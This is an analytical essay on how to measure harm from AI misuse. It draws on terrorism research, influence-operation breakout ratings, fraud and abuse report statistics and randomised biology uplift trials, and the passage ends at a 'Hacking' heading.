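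That figure is probably much too high. A successful attack is almost certain to enter the data, but plotters who lose interest before anyone notices them leave no record, so the 22 plots overrepresent successes. The calculation also assumes that the people the authorities caught were as capable as those they missed.

In *American jihadi terrorism*, Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues (2016) tested that assumption by comparing killers with unsuccessful plotters in the United States between 1990 and 2014. They excluded the 2002 "Beltway sniper" murders from some comparisons because that one series dominated the small number of deadly attacks.

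| Characteristic | Deadly attacks | Unsuccessful plots |
|---|---|---|
| Used or planned to use a bomb | 8% | 67% |
| Targeted ordinary citizens | 62% | Under 20% |
| An offender had travelled abroad to train or fight | 38% | 23% |
| Offenders with previous arrests | 20% | 38% |
| Offenders who were US citizens | 28% | 52% |

The difference in foreign travel wasn't statistically significant, and there were too few deadly attacks to test the differences in weapons and targets. Even so, Gruenewald and colleagues doubt that the two groups are the same kind of people. The plotters may have lacked the skill or resources for the attacks they imagined. Policing may also explain some of the differences, since it changed after 2001, when the FBI gained wider powers and began to investigate people much earlier.

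The dispute is sharpest over informants. Federal undercover agents took part in 42% of the unsuccessful plots in the study, and informants in over 64%. Counterterrorism officials regard foiled plots as victories, while civil rights groups have questioned whether the police largely manufactured some of them. In a 2014 case, a 20-year-old student had posted online that he wanted to join "Allah's army", and an FBI informant was among the people who befriended and encouraged him. Investigators suspected him of planning to bomb the Los Angeles subway. They arrested him as he tried to enter Canada on his way to Syria, and he later said he had no memory of the subway plot.

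A conviction after a sting shows that the defendant was willing to commit the crime, but not that they could have obtained a working bomb, since the law doesn't require the attempt to have been possible. Willingness matters because a defendant can claim entrapment only if the government induced the crime and the defendant wasn't already inclined to commit it. At the time of the study, that defence had never worked in a terrorism case. Stings may also explain part of the difference in weapons, because some plotters chose a bomb after an undercover officer had offered one. Kaplan's estimate of the number of plots under way at any time, which is based partly on arrests, presumably includes some that would have stalled without an informant.

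The European evidence suggests the opposite. Nesser finds that attacks by one person with simple weapons tend to succeed, while the authorities disproportionately stop complex plots by groups, which have to communicate and acquire explosives. A 2016 Norwegian study that Nesser cites found that single attackers escaped detection in 57% of cases and groups in 26%. Some foiled plots were also far larger than any that succeeded. The 2006 plan to blow up several transatlantic airliners could have killed more people than all jihadist attacks in Europe since the 1990s.

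These findings are compatible because foiled plots can be less likely to succeed than the ones the authorities miss, but still have done much more damage if they had succeeded. In the identity, c is lower and L is higher for foiled plots, so the harm that the authorities prevented could be small or very large. A handful of plots like the one against the airliners may account for much of it.

### Would a disrupted AI operation have succeeded?

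When a provider reports that it disrupted an operation, the reader needs to know what would have happened otherwise. The terrorism research gives two reasons for caution. Many operations are at an early stage when the provider finds them, like the 61 plots authorities discovered when the plotters had only expressed an intention. The people a provider catches may also be less capable than those it misses, or more ambitious and therefore easier to notice.

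Disruption is also much weaker than foiling. Most of the foiled terrorists went to prison, while a banned scammer loses an account. The Model Penal Code has a defence for people who abandon a crime, but it excludes those who merely switch to a similar objective or victim, or stop because the risk of detection has risen. A scammer who responds to a ban by opening an account elsewhere has given up even less. The harm that a disruption prevents is therefore

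harm prevented = (c_a − c_b) × L

where c_a is the probability that the operation would have succeeded if the provider had left it alone, c_b is the probability that it succeeds despite the disruption, and L is the loss if it does. For simplicity, this assumes that the disruption doesn't change L. Suppose an operation had a 30% chance of taking $1 million from its victims, and still has a 20% chance after the ban. The ban prevented an expected loss of $100,000. Someone who treats every disrupted operation as a crime prevented is assuming that c_a is 100% and c_b is zero. The value of c_b depends heavily on displacement, which a later section covers.

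The Chinese campaign against the Japanese prime minister apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it, which shows that c_b can be far from zero. In a list of refused requests, that case would count as a success for the safeguards.

A model can also make a user look more dangerous than they are, somewhat as an informant can. Someone with a vague idea may receive a detailed plan that they could not have written and cannot carry out. An investigator who later reads the conversation will find specific targets, tools and timings, much of which the model supplied. But unlike an inert bomb from an informant, the model's help may work, and then it also makes the user more capable.

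Providers could make their lists of disrupted operations more informative by adopting Nesser's rule for including foiled plots. Nesser looks for evidence of an intention, a specified target and material steps towards an attack. Nesser puts plots with good evidence of all three in the top category and those with good evidence of two in the next, and leaves out plots where all three are uncertain. Applied to AI misuse, the rule would separate a scammer who has a website, a payment account and a list of targets from someone who once asked how a scam works.

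To estimate c_a itself, a provider could look at delays in its investigations. Some operations run longer only because the investigators were busy. If the order of investigation had little to do with how serious the cases were, the operations with the longest delays would show what the others would have done with more time. Investigators normally deal with the most alarming cases first, so the provider would have to compare cases that had looked equally serious at the start. It would also need to find out what happened to the victims, which is usually the hardest part.

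### How far the analogy with crime goes

The comparison with burglary works best once an AI user has started attacking a particular victim. A company that finds a failed break-in in its server logs is much like a householder who finds a scratched lock. It may not report the attempt, and is more likely to report a break-in that succeeded. Over several years, better defences could first increase the number of failed attempts and then discourage intruders from trying.

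An attempt that fails early may have no victim to survey. When someone has a model write malware and never uses it, or a spam filter deletes an AI-written phishing email, nobody outside the provider or the email company may ever know. The British Crime Survey that Budd used didn't try to measure fraud, because its designers thought victims would often be unaware of it. The reporting correction that works for burglary therefore has no equivalent for much AI misuse, and a completion rate based on victims' reports could be too high by a factor of ten or more, as in the invented scam above.

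AI misuse is also cheap to repeat. A burglar who fails has spent an evening and risked arrest, so after a few failures it makes sense to stop. Someone whose request a model refuses can rephrase it within seconds. If each try has a 1% chance of working and the tries are independent, a person who makes 300 of them has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Real attempts won't be independent, because someone who fails for lack of skill will probably keep failing for the same reason. But a low completion rate per attempt is much less reassuring when trying again takes almost no effort or money. Easy retrying also weakens the second half of Farrell's explanation, that repeated failure eventually drives offenders away. Bans make retrying somewhat harder, particularly if opening a new account takes time or money.

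One AI user can also make thousands of attempts, as the dating-app studio did with its chatbots, so a few prolific actors can determine the overall completion rate. Suppose 100 careful fraudsters each approach one victim and half of them succeed, while one spammer approaches 10,000 people and succeeds with 10. Together they complete 60 frauds in 10,100 attempts, a rate of 0.6%, even though the typical fraudster succeeds half the time. If a provider stops the spammer, the completion rate rises to 50%, but the number of frauds falls by only a sixth.

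## What do records of actual harm show?

An analyst can also start from harm that occurred and ask whether anyone used AI to cause it. A record of losses gives the product N × c × L directly, so the analyst doesn't need to know how many people tried or how often they succeeded. But it is hard to decide which losses to count, because victims usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the messages they received.

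### How far propaganda spreads

Influence operations rarely leave a loss that anyone can add up, so researchers mostly measure how far the content travelled. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020 while investigating such operations at the research firm Graphika. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, sorts operations into six categories:

| Category | How far the operation got |
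|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

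The scale uses only evidence that outsiders can observe and check, most of it available as soon as the content is posted. As Brookings explains, this lets analysts rate an operation without measuring whether the people it targeted changed their behaviour. A high rating therefore doesn't show that anyone changed their mind or their vote.

An influence operation can spread widely without persuading people. The Russian Internet Research Agency's operation during the 2016 US election campaign would rank near the top of the scale of spread. Eady and colleagues (2023) matched the Twitter feeds of about 1,500 Americans to surveys taken during the campaign and found no meaningful relationship between seeing the agency's posts and changes in attitudes or voting. A small group of users, mainly strong Republicans, accounted for most of the exposure.

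The categories are also only ranks. A Category Four rating does not necessarily mean an operation did twice the harm of a Category Two, so it makes no sense to average the ratings or multiply them by a number of operations. One comment from a well-known politician can raise an operation several categories even if few people see the rest of its output, and an operation that calls for violence is rated Category Six even if nobody reads its content.

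#### The first Category Five

OpenAI named the Russian operation behind the research centre in Latin America "Dark Clark", after Mia Clark, the fake persona who apparently ran the centre. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), this is the first Category Five operation that OpenAI has disrupted.

The rating seems to be based largely on one episode. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they wrote to schools in Lima, posing as the regional education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place, and a Polish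 outlet picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

The evidence for this chain of events is stronger at the end than at the beginning. The politician's reaction is public, but the story about the fake emails comes from the operators' own reports to a superior, which they wrote with ChatGPT. OpenAI found that they also took credit for things they had nothing to do with. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) gives two examples of doubtful credit: a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and graffiti against him in Buenos Aires. Researchers had earlier linked both to Politology, a Russian influence network. If Dark Clark is part of Politology, which OpenAI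 couldn't determine, the operators may have been telling the truth about those two.

Five seems reasonable, because one politician's suggestion isn't a policy and the school's event also provided material for the operation's news stories. There is still a case for a Six, since a school holding an event is a concrete action.

Category Five describes the whole operation, and AI may have contributed little to its reach. In most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to create campaign content, though the exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk reports that fact-checkers and officials publicly rebutted some of the operation's false claims, but does not say how many of those claims came from AI-written material.

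In the same report, OpenAI gave an Iranian operation two ratings. It rated the almost 100 articles that the operators placed in outlets under seven fake bylines as Category Four, and their batches of social media comments, which drew little engagement, as Category Two. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but follower counts are a poor measure of how many people read the articles. At least one persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, where anyone can join and publish without prior staff review, so appearing there is weaker evidence of media amplification than persuading an editor. Across the 30 covert influence operations OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, those that got content into real media outlets tended to reach further than those relying on fake accounts.

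#### A thousand accounts and twenty-nine

One of Anthropic's cases shows how little an operation's size can reveal about its reach. The Malaysian election-manipulation platform, GTG-84005, ran about a thousand fake accounts on X and a fake news site, and produced a series of fabricated dossiers on an opposition politician and civil-society groups. It also profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two because it found no sign that it had spread into authentic communities.

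The millions of views and likes on the platform's own dashboard may not have come from people, so the dashboard could show complete success even if no Malaysian saw anything. The software had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive, and someone requested a million for the prime minister's account.

One person with 29 Claude accounts ran GTG-54006, the fake-news operation in Bangladesh. The actor's program had Claude write batches of 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The results went into livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok for rural supporters of the Awami League, the party ousted in 2024. Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but no evidence that the content reached a wider audience. It still rated the operation Category Three, one step above the Malaysian one.

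### Do the companies apply the scale consistently?

By Nimmo's definitions, the Bangladeshi case looks like Category Two. Category Three requires several platforms and several communities. The case involved three platforms, but Anthropic describes only one intended audience. The Category Three rating could be right if the channels served different groups of people, but the published evidence doesn't show that they did.

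This table compares nine ratings with the evidence the companies gave for them. The last column applies Nimmo's definitions literally.

| Operation | Company's rating | Evidence of spread | Literal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaign on US data centres (OpenAI) | One | Fake accounts, no meaningful breakout | One or Two |
| "Vague Focus" (OpenAI) | Low Two | Several platforms, little pickup by real people | Two |
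| Fake Israeli think tank (OpenAI) | Low Three | Several platforms, some breakout to real audiences | Three |
| Kenyan fake grassroots posts (Anthropic) | One | One platform, no real people reached | One |
| Malaysian platform (Anthropic) | Two | Several platforms, no breakout | Two |
| Iranian exile group (Anthropic) | Two | The group's own media and amplifier accounts | Two |
| Bangladeshi fake news (Anthropic) | Three | Three platforms, no wider audience found | Two |
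| UAE campaign on Sudan (Anthropic) | Three | Several platforms, about 300 fake accounts | Two |
| Iranian state propaganda bodies (Anthropic) | Three | Channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards, on several platforms | Two or Three |

OpenAI's ratings mostly fit the category definitions, with the possible exception of the data-centre campaign. PC Gamer describes that campaign's material appearing on both X and Facebook, which would put it in Category Two unless the rating covers only part of the activity. OpenAI placed the fake think tank at the bottom of Category Three because there was some sign of real audiences, chiefly Telegram channels that generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Follower counts can be misleading, though. In the Vague Focus case, OpenAI discounted an X account with 17,000 followers because it had been created in 2014 under another name and then left inactive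 for about a decade, which suggested that someone had hijacked it.

Anthropic seems to treat activity on several platforms as enough for a Category Three rating in some cases but not others. Its explanation of the UAE rating mentions several platforms but not several communities. All the doubtful Anthropic ratings are too high rather than too low, so comparing the two companies by their share of Category Three operations would overstate how many people propagandists using Claude reach. OpenAI has an advantage in applying the scale because Nimmo now works there as an investigator. The ratings in dispute are off by only one category, but the line between Two and Three separates operations that reach only their own accounts from those that reach strangers.

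#### Harm without spread

Some operations can do harm without a large audience. People linked to the Iranian exile group in the table, the People's Mojahedin Organization (MEK), had an AI agent copy a real activist's Telegram account. Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style and then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know. The operation also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. If the authorities there obtained those files, the people in them could be in serious danger, but the operation would still be a Two.

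*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the Breakout Scale works for operations meant to go viral but fails for others. It proposes also accounting for individual conversations between people and AI, and for how far fake personas have become part of a community. Both seem worth measuring, but they are harder to observe from outside than a news article, and part of the Breakout Scale's appeal is that other researchers can check its ratings.

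State media raise another problem, because they already have an audience, most of which would have been watching anyway. Anthropic banned four accounts whose users produced material for Russian outlets including RT, Sputnik and RIA Novosti. It matched one piece of Claude's output to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views and another to copy that went out on air. Anthropic couldn't tell what share of the outlets' total output involved Claude, and it gave this case no Breakout category. The right category isn't obvious, since "amplified by mainstream media" means something different when a state broadcaster runs the operation.

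### Fraud and hacking

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center takes reports of online crime from the public. Its report for 2025 counted about a million complaints, with losses of nearly $21 billion. About 22,000 of those complaints were linked to AI, with losses of roughly $893 million, mostly from investment fraud. AI-related complaints therefore accounted for about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the losses.

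The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, twice the average for all complaints. Investment fraud costs its victims far more than most online crime, with or without AI, so a group of complaints dominated by it will have a high average. The difference therefore doesn't show that AI doubles what a scammer can take.

Whether a complaint counts as AI-related depends largely on what the victim noticed and wrote down. Someone who sees a fake video of a celebrity may well mention AI, but someone who spends three months exchanging messages with a scammer who pasted each reply from ChatGPT has no reason to. Complaints can also be wrongly counted as AI-related. "AI trading" is a popular bait, so a victim who put money into a supposed AI trading robot may mention AI even though the criminals used none.

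These two errors don't cancel, as an example with **invented numbers** shows. Suppose there are a million frauds and criminals used AI in 50,000 of them. One in ten victims of those frauds mentions AI, and so does one in a hundred of the other victims:

50,000 × 10% + 950,000 × 1% = 5,000 + 9,500 = 14,500

The count is less than a third of the true number of AI-assisted frauds, and about two-thirds of the complaints in it didn't involve AI. If AI-assisted frauds then double to 100,000 while the total number of frauds stays the same, the count rises by only 31%, to 19,000. A trend in such complaints can therefore badly understate a real change. It can also show an increase that didn't happen if news coverage makes more victims suspect AI.

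The $893 million could be higher or lower than the harm attributable to AI. It leaves out losses that victims never reported and frauds in which nobody noticed the AI. But it includes frauds in which AI was only the bait and frauds that the same criminals would have carried out without AI.

Verizon's 2026 breach report has better evidence of harm because its breaches are confirmed, but investigators seldom learn how the attacker prepared the attack. A stolen mailbox looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote the phishing email. Verizon's findings on how attackers use AI come from the banned Anthropic accounts described earlier, so they are about attempts, even though they appear in a report about breaches. The accounts and the breaches aren't linked case by case, so dividing the number of accounts by the number of breaches wouldn't give the share of breaches that involved AI.

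A third kind of evidence comes from the forums where criminals trade tools and advice. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas studied how forum members discussed AI after ChatGPT's release. They found much less disruption than the security industry had predicted. Coding assistants mostly helped people who could already program, and AI was most useful in schemes that were already heavily automated, such as running social media bots.

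Forum posts are useful evidence because no AI company selected them, and people complaining to each other about a tool have little reason to exaggerate its success. But the posts reveal AI use only when members mention it. Forums also attract beginners and people selling services. A spy agency won't post there, and a criminal with a profitable new method may prefer to keep quiet. These results are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of a lone hacktivist getting inside 14 organisations, unless Anthropic's cases come from a small group well ahead of the ordinary forum member, which seems likely. Models also improved a great deal during 2026, so the finding may already be out of date.

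### Incident databases and abuse reports

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of cases in which AI systems caused harm or failed in use. Contributors submit reports, volunteer editors review them, and the database groups coverage of the same event into one incident. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) counted 869 incidents as of January 2025, based on 4,406 media reports. When they sorted the incidents by type, malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share.

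That ranking partly reflects what journalists cover. For a harm to enter the database, it normally has to reach a reporter, the reporter has to learn that AI was involved, and someone has to submit the article. A deepfake of a politician can be reported and submitted within hours, but reporters will probably never hear about a pensioner who loses her savings to a chatbot. The count can grow because there is more harm, because more reporters cover the subject or because more volunteers submit articles, and it is impossible to tell which from the total alone.

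The AI Incident Database can also record attempts as harm. One entry covers influence campaigns by Russian, Chinese, Iranian and Israeli operators who allegedly used OpenAI's models, and lists the United States, Ukraine, Latvia and "General public" among those harmed. The operators match those in OpenAI's first report on influence operations, from May 2024, which rated none of the five campaigns above Category Two. A researcher who counts the entry as realised harm is counting a threat report a second time, as harm instead of attempted misuse.

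Insurance claims could eventually make a better record, since insurers check a loss before they pay for it. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers pool their incident data and that governments require disclosure of severe AI incidents, much as US securities rules already do for cyberattacks. Most cover for AI risk is currently "silent", meaning that it comes from older cyber and liability policies that don't mention AI. An insurer may therefore pay for an AI-assisted fraud without recording that AI was involved.

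#### A million reports, mostly from one company

US law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Reports linked to generative AI rose from 67,000 in 2024 to more than a million in 2025, which looks like a fifteenfold increase in abuse involving AI.

Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the "AI-related" reports NCMEC received in 2025 came from Amazon, which had scanned data it collected from outside sources to train its AI models. Amazon checked the files against digital fingerprints of known abuse images and removed the matches before training. The reports were called "AI-related" because Amazon had collected the files for AI training, not because anyone had used AI to make them. Amazon said it had set its filter to over-report, so some of the matches will have been false.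 NCMEC said it could do little with the reports because Amazon did not say where the files had come from.

The surge mainly reflects Amazon's decision to scan its data, though the images were real evidence of abuse and worth finding. If Amazon stops collecting new data next year, the count could fall by most of a million without any change in what offenders do.

AI-generated abuse material does appear to be increasing. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts look at the material itself, confirmed 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. That number also depends on where the analysts look, but only an enormous change in how they search could explain the increase, and video generators improved a lot in that period. The charity's count, though smaller, is the better guide because its analysts confirmed that AI had made each video.

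### Giving AI too much credit

In April 2025, researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security published a working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, which attributed some 80% of the roughly 2,800 ransomware incidents it examined to criminals who used AI. The figure circulated for months before security researchers looked closely at it. One of them, Kevin Beaumont, pointed out that the paper treated almost every major ransomware group as a user of AI without good evidence, and that it included malware that had been defunct for years. MIT withdrew the paper that autumn.

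Even good evidence about the groups would not have made the 80% figure a measure of the harm caused by AI, which is how many readers took it. A gang that uses a chatbot to translate its ransom notes counts as using AI, but its attacks would go ahead without the chatbot. Applying the 80% to the roughly $820 million that victims paid in ransoms in 2025 would have attributed about $660 million to AI, but the paper provided no basis for attributing any particular share.

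Headlines presented PromptLock, a research prototype with no victims, as a new criminal weapon. The security company ESET announced in August 2025 that it had found the program and called it the first known AI-powered ransomware. PromptLock used an open-weight model to write scripts that searched a computer's files, copied them and encrypted them. ESET said that it looked like a proof of concept and that it hadn't seen it used in an attack. Researchers at New York University had built it and, while testing it, uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service where people check files for malware.

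ESET's technical description was sound, but inferring a crime from the file was a mistake. VirusTotal collects uploads from students, researchers and security companies as well as from victims, so finding a sample there shows only that somebody wrote the program. Analysts should identify at least one affected organisation before adding a new kind of malware to a record of harm.

Both errors probably lasted as long as they did because they confirmed what people expected. There are no comparably famous cases in which analysts missed AI's role, but this is weak evidence that such cases are rare. People can debunk a false claim that a fraud used AI, but when nobody suspected AI, there is no claim to check and the fraud stays in the ordinary statistics.

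### What happened after the ban

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence. Staff discussed whether to tell the police, but the company decided that the conversations didn't meet its threshold for a referral, which was a credible and imminent plan to harm others. It contacted the police only after the shooting. It later found that the shooter had opened a second account after the ban. OpenAI has since changed its criteria and said it would have referred the case under the new ones.

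This case differs from the others in this section because the provider had a record of the person before the harm occurred. In OpenAI's 2025 files, it would have looked like a success because the company had detected and banned a dangerous user. The ban shows that a provider can lose track of a user who is still dangerous. It does not show that ChatGPT contributed to the killings or that a referral would have prevented them.

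This one case isn't enough to justify a general rule, such as requiring companies to report every user they ban over violent content. The case came to light because of the killings, and nobody hears about the banned users who were writing a crime novel or who were angry for a week and then got over it. Without knowing how many of those users there were, it's impossible to say how strong a warning the ban was.

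Systematic follow-up would supply that number. Criminologists take everyone released from prison in a given year and check how many are convicted again within a fixed period. Similarly, a provider could take all the accounts it banned for violent content in one year, or a random sample of them, and have a trusted third party check the account holders' names against police and court records two years later.

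Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the provider follows 10,000 such users and finds that three later committed serious violence. Referring every banned user to the police would have meant more than 3,000 referrals for each violent offender. If two of the three were among the 200 cases that staff had rated most alarming, referring only those 200 would have meant 100 referrals per offender, which police might be able to handle. The follow-up would show how well the staff's ratings predicted violence, and the provider could use that evidence to set its referral threshold instead of relying on one terrible case.

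A small follow-up could easily give false comfort. If the provider checks 1,000 users and finds no violence at all, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of finding none:

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Among 100,000 banned users, 0.3% would be 300 people. Very rare harms need very large samples, probably pooled from several providers.

For fraud and propaganda, useful results would come much sooner, because banned operators often return. The tip that led Anthropic to the Kenyan network concerned an actor who had returned to OpenAI's platform after a ban, and OpenAI has linked the A2Z operators to a later operation on Claude. Providers could estimate c_b, the chance that an operation succeeds despite the disruption, by following a few hundred banned scammers, checking for new accounts and asking banks and police about the payment details the scammers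 had used.

The main obstacle to checking users' later police records is identifying the users. Many accounts have only an email address and a borrowed phone number, and the users who are hardest to identify are probably the most careful criminals. These checks also intrude on the privacy of many people who did nothing wrong, which is a reason to have an outside body match the records and return only totals. Providers would still learn less about users who vanish than about those who come back under the same name. No provider appears to have published a follow-up of either kind.

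## How much of the harm would have happened without AI?

Analysts can't observe how much harm would have occurred without AI, so they have to estimate it from experiments, expert judgment, or the rare cases in which someone recorded an actor's work before and after they adopted AI.

### Without what?

The harm someone does with AI should be compared with the harm the same person would have done using the best alternative they would realistically have turned to. For a scammer writing to victims in Japanese, that alternative might be a translation website, a hired translator or another company's chatbot. For someone writing malware, it might be a search engine or a programmer for hire. Comparing AI users with people who have no help would overstate how much harm AI adds.

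Anthropic writes that a hacktivist, various individuals out for money and a state espionage operator each ran campaigns that a year earlier "would have required many skilled operators". But without Claude, the hacktivist would probably have attacked fewer organisations rather than recruited a team. The harm attributable to AI is whatever harm they did beyond that.

When the best alternative is another company's model, the comparison measures only what one provider's model adds to a world that already has AI. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of this kind. Reflection, the company behind Beam, tested whether novices planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus got more help from Beam than from a rival model, Kimi K3. That was the right comparison for deciding whether to release Beam. The company concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift. Comparing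 two models can't establish this, since both might help a great deal, so the conclusion has to rest on how the plans scored against the trial's list of 14 things a workable plan should contain.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that without AI people would have attempted some fraud 1,000 times in a year and succeeded 4% of the time, completing 40 frauds. With AI, they attempt it 1,500 times and succeed 5% of the time, completing 75. Of those 75 frauds, 35 would not have happened without AI, so the share attributable to AI is 47%.

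More attempts alone would have added 20 frauds (1,500 × 4% = 60), and a higher completion rate alone would have added 10 (1,000 × 5% = 50). The remaining five arise because the 500 extra attempts also succeed at the higher rate.

There is a shortcut for the share. If R is the harm with AI divided by the harm without it, then

attributable share = 1 − 1/R

Here R is 75/40, or 1.875, and 35 of the 75 frauds are attributable to AI. The criminals may have used AI in all 75, so a count of frauds involving AI could be more than twice the attributable number. Nobody can tell which 35 were the extra ones. If AI doubles the harm, half of it is attributable to AI, and if AI raises the harm by 40%, the share is 29%.

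So far the average loss has stayed the same. If it is $10,000 without AI, the 40 frauds would have cost $400,000, and the answer then depends heavily on what AI does to the size of each fraud:

| Average loss with AI | Total loss with AI | Attributable loss | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $900,000 | $500,000 | 56% |
| $10,000 | $750,000 | $350,000 | 47% |
| $6,000 | $450,000 | $50,000 | 11% |
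| $5,000 | $375,000 | −$25,000 | None |

The average could fall if AI makes it worth a criminal's time to cheat people out of small amounts. In the last row, AI nearly doubles the number of frauds, but victims lose slightly less in total.

The weakest numbers in the example are the 1,000 attempts and the 4% completion rate. An analyst might take them from the year before the AI tools appeared, but fraud could have grown anyway. If people would have made 1,300 attempts without AI, they would have completed 52 at the same rate, and the share attributable to AI would drop from 47% to 31%.

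A single provider's model can add very little harm even when AI's total effect is large. Suppose three companies offer equally good models, and scammers complete 75 frauds, compared with 40 if there were no AI. If any one company withdrew its model, nearly all the scammers using it would switch to the other two, and completed frauds would fall only to 73. By this measure each model adds two frauds, or six in total, although AI adds 35. Estimates for individual providers therefore can't be summed to get the total effect of AI.

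### How Anthropic judges uplift

In its threat reports, Anthropic assesses uplift by trying to determine how adopting AI changed an actor's speed, scale and depth. In the identity N × c × L, greater speed and scale mostly raise the number of attempts (N). Depth seems to mean how far an actor gets into a target and how much of it they understand, so greater depth would raise the completion rate (c) or the loss (L).

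One suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, the data-theft collective, copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. That is fast, but to say how much AI sped up the theft, Anthropic would need to know how long the same people took to do something similar before they had Claude. The firms that investigated the collective's earlier break-ins could probably supply some timings. Extra speed may also add no harm. If a victim won't notice the theft until Monday, the thief gains little by finishing on Saturday instead of Sunday.

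Guru and colleagues gave each of the 832 banned accounts in their study a score from 0 to 100 on Anthropic's AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). The score adds points for how threatening the actor is, how much the model contributed to the harm the actor asked for, and the observed or potential impact.

Ordinary formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. The reasoning is that an attack fails if it lacks an essential ingredient. Guru and colleagues wanted to rank cases by how much attention defenders should give them, and multiplying works badly for that. Someone who has used Claude to write working malware but has no known victim would score zero for impact, and so zero overall, even though this is when Anthropic would most like to step in.

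Suppose each component is scored out of 10. One actor gets 9 for threat, 9 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact, and another gets 6 for each. Both sums are 18, but the products are 0 and 216. Ranking the two actors equally on a list of cases to investigate seems reasonable, but it would be wrong to treat them as equally harmful, because the first hasn't yet hurt anybody. Guru and colleagues say the scores measure how concerning a case is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

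ARiES isn't a measure of uplift either, though Guru and colleagues sometimes treat it as one. They found that an actor's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), and concluded that the malicious actors who get the most uplift are not necessarily the more skilled ones. But the rest of the score includes impact, so some actors may have scored high just because they attacked important targets. The points for the model's contribution alone would be a better guide to uplift, provided the analyst also subtracted what the actor could have done with another tool.

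### What controlled trials have measured

Researchers can get the missing comparison from a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to work with or without AI. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so the group without AI provides an estimate of c₀. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that "uplift" in such trials usually means a change in what people can do because they have access to AI. The word covers useful abilities as well as dangerous ones. A trial therefore measures one component of attributable harm, but not how many people would try the crime or what the victims would lose.

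#### Biology

The largest trial in a physical biology laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to work on five tasks that model the skills needed to make a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

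The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect, so this result doesn't rule out uplift. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. With only nine successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If AI changed only the success rate, about 30% of successes would be attributable to it at the 1.42 estimate. The share would be 62% at the top of the range, while at the bottom AI would have lowered the success rate.

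A larger share of the AI users completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they grew cells about six days sooner. But their opinion of AI's usefulness fell over the eight weeks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. That rating makes sense if much laboratory work is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

Written tests give much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on exam-style questions and computer-based tasks, using models of about the same age. Access to AI multiplied their accuracy by 4.16, according to the comparison of studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The laboratory trial is a much better guide to c, despite its small number of successes, because answering exam questions correctly isn't the same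 as completing a crime. Using 4.16 in the formula instead would attribute three-quarters of all successes to AI.

Results for novices also don't apply to everyone else. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that state programmes and similarly equipped groups may gain proportionally less from AI because they are already capable. It also argues that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms, because these groups have the specialists and equipment to use it.

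#### Hacking

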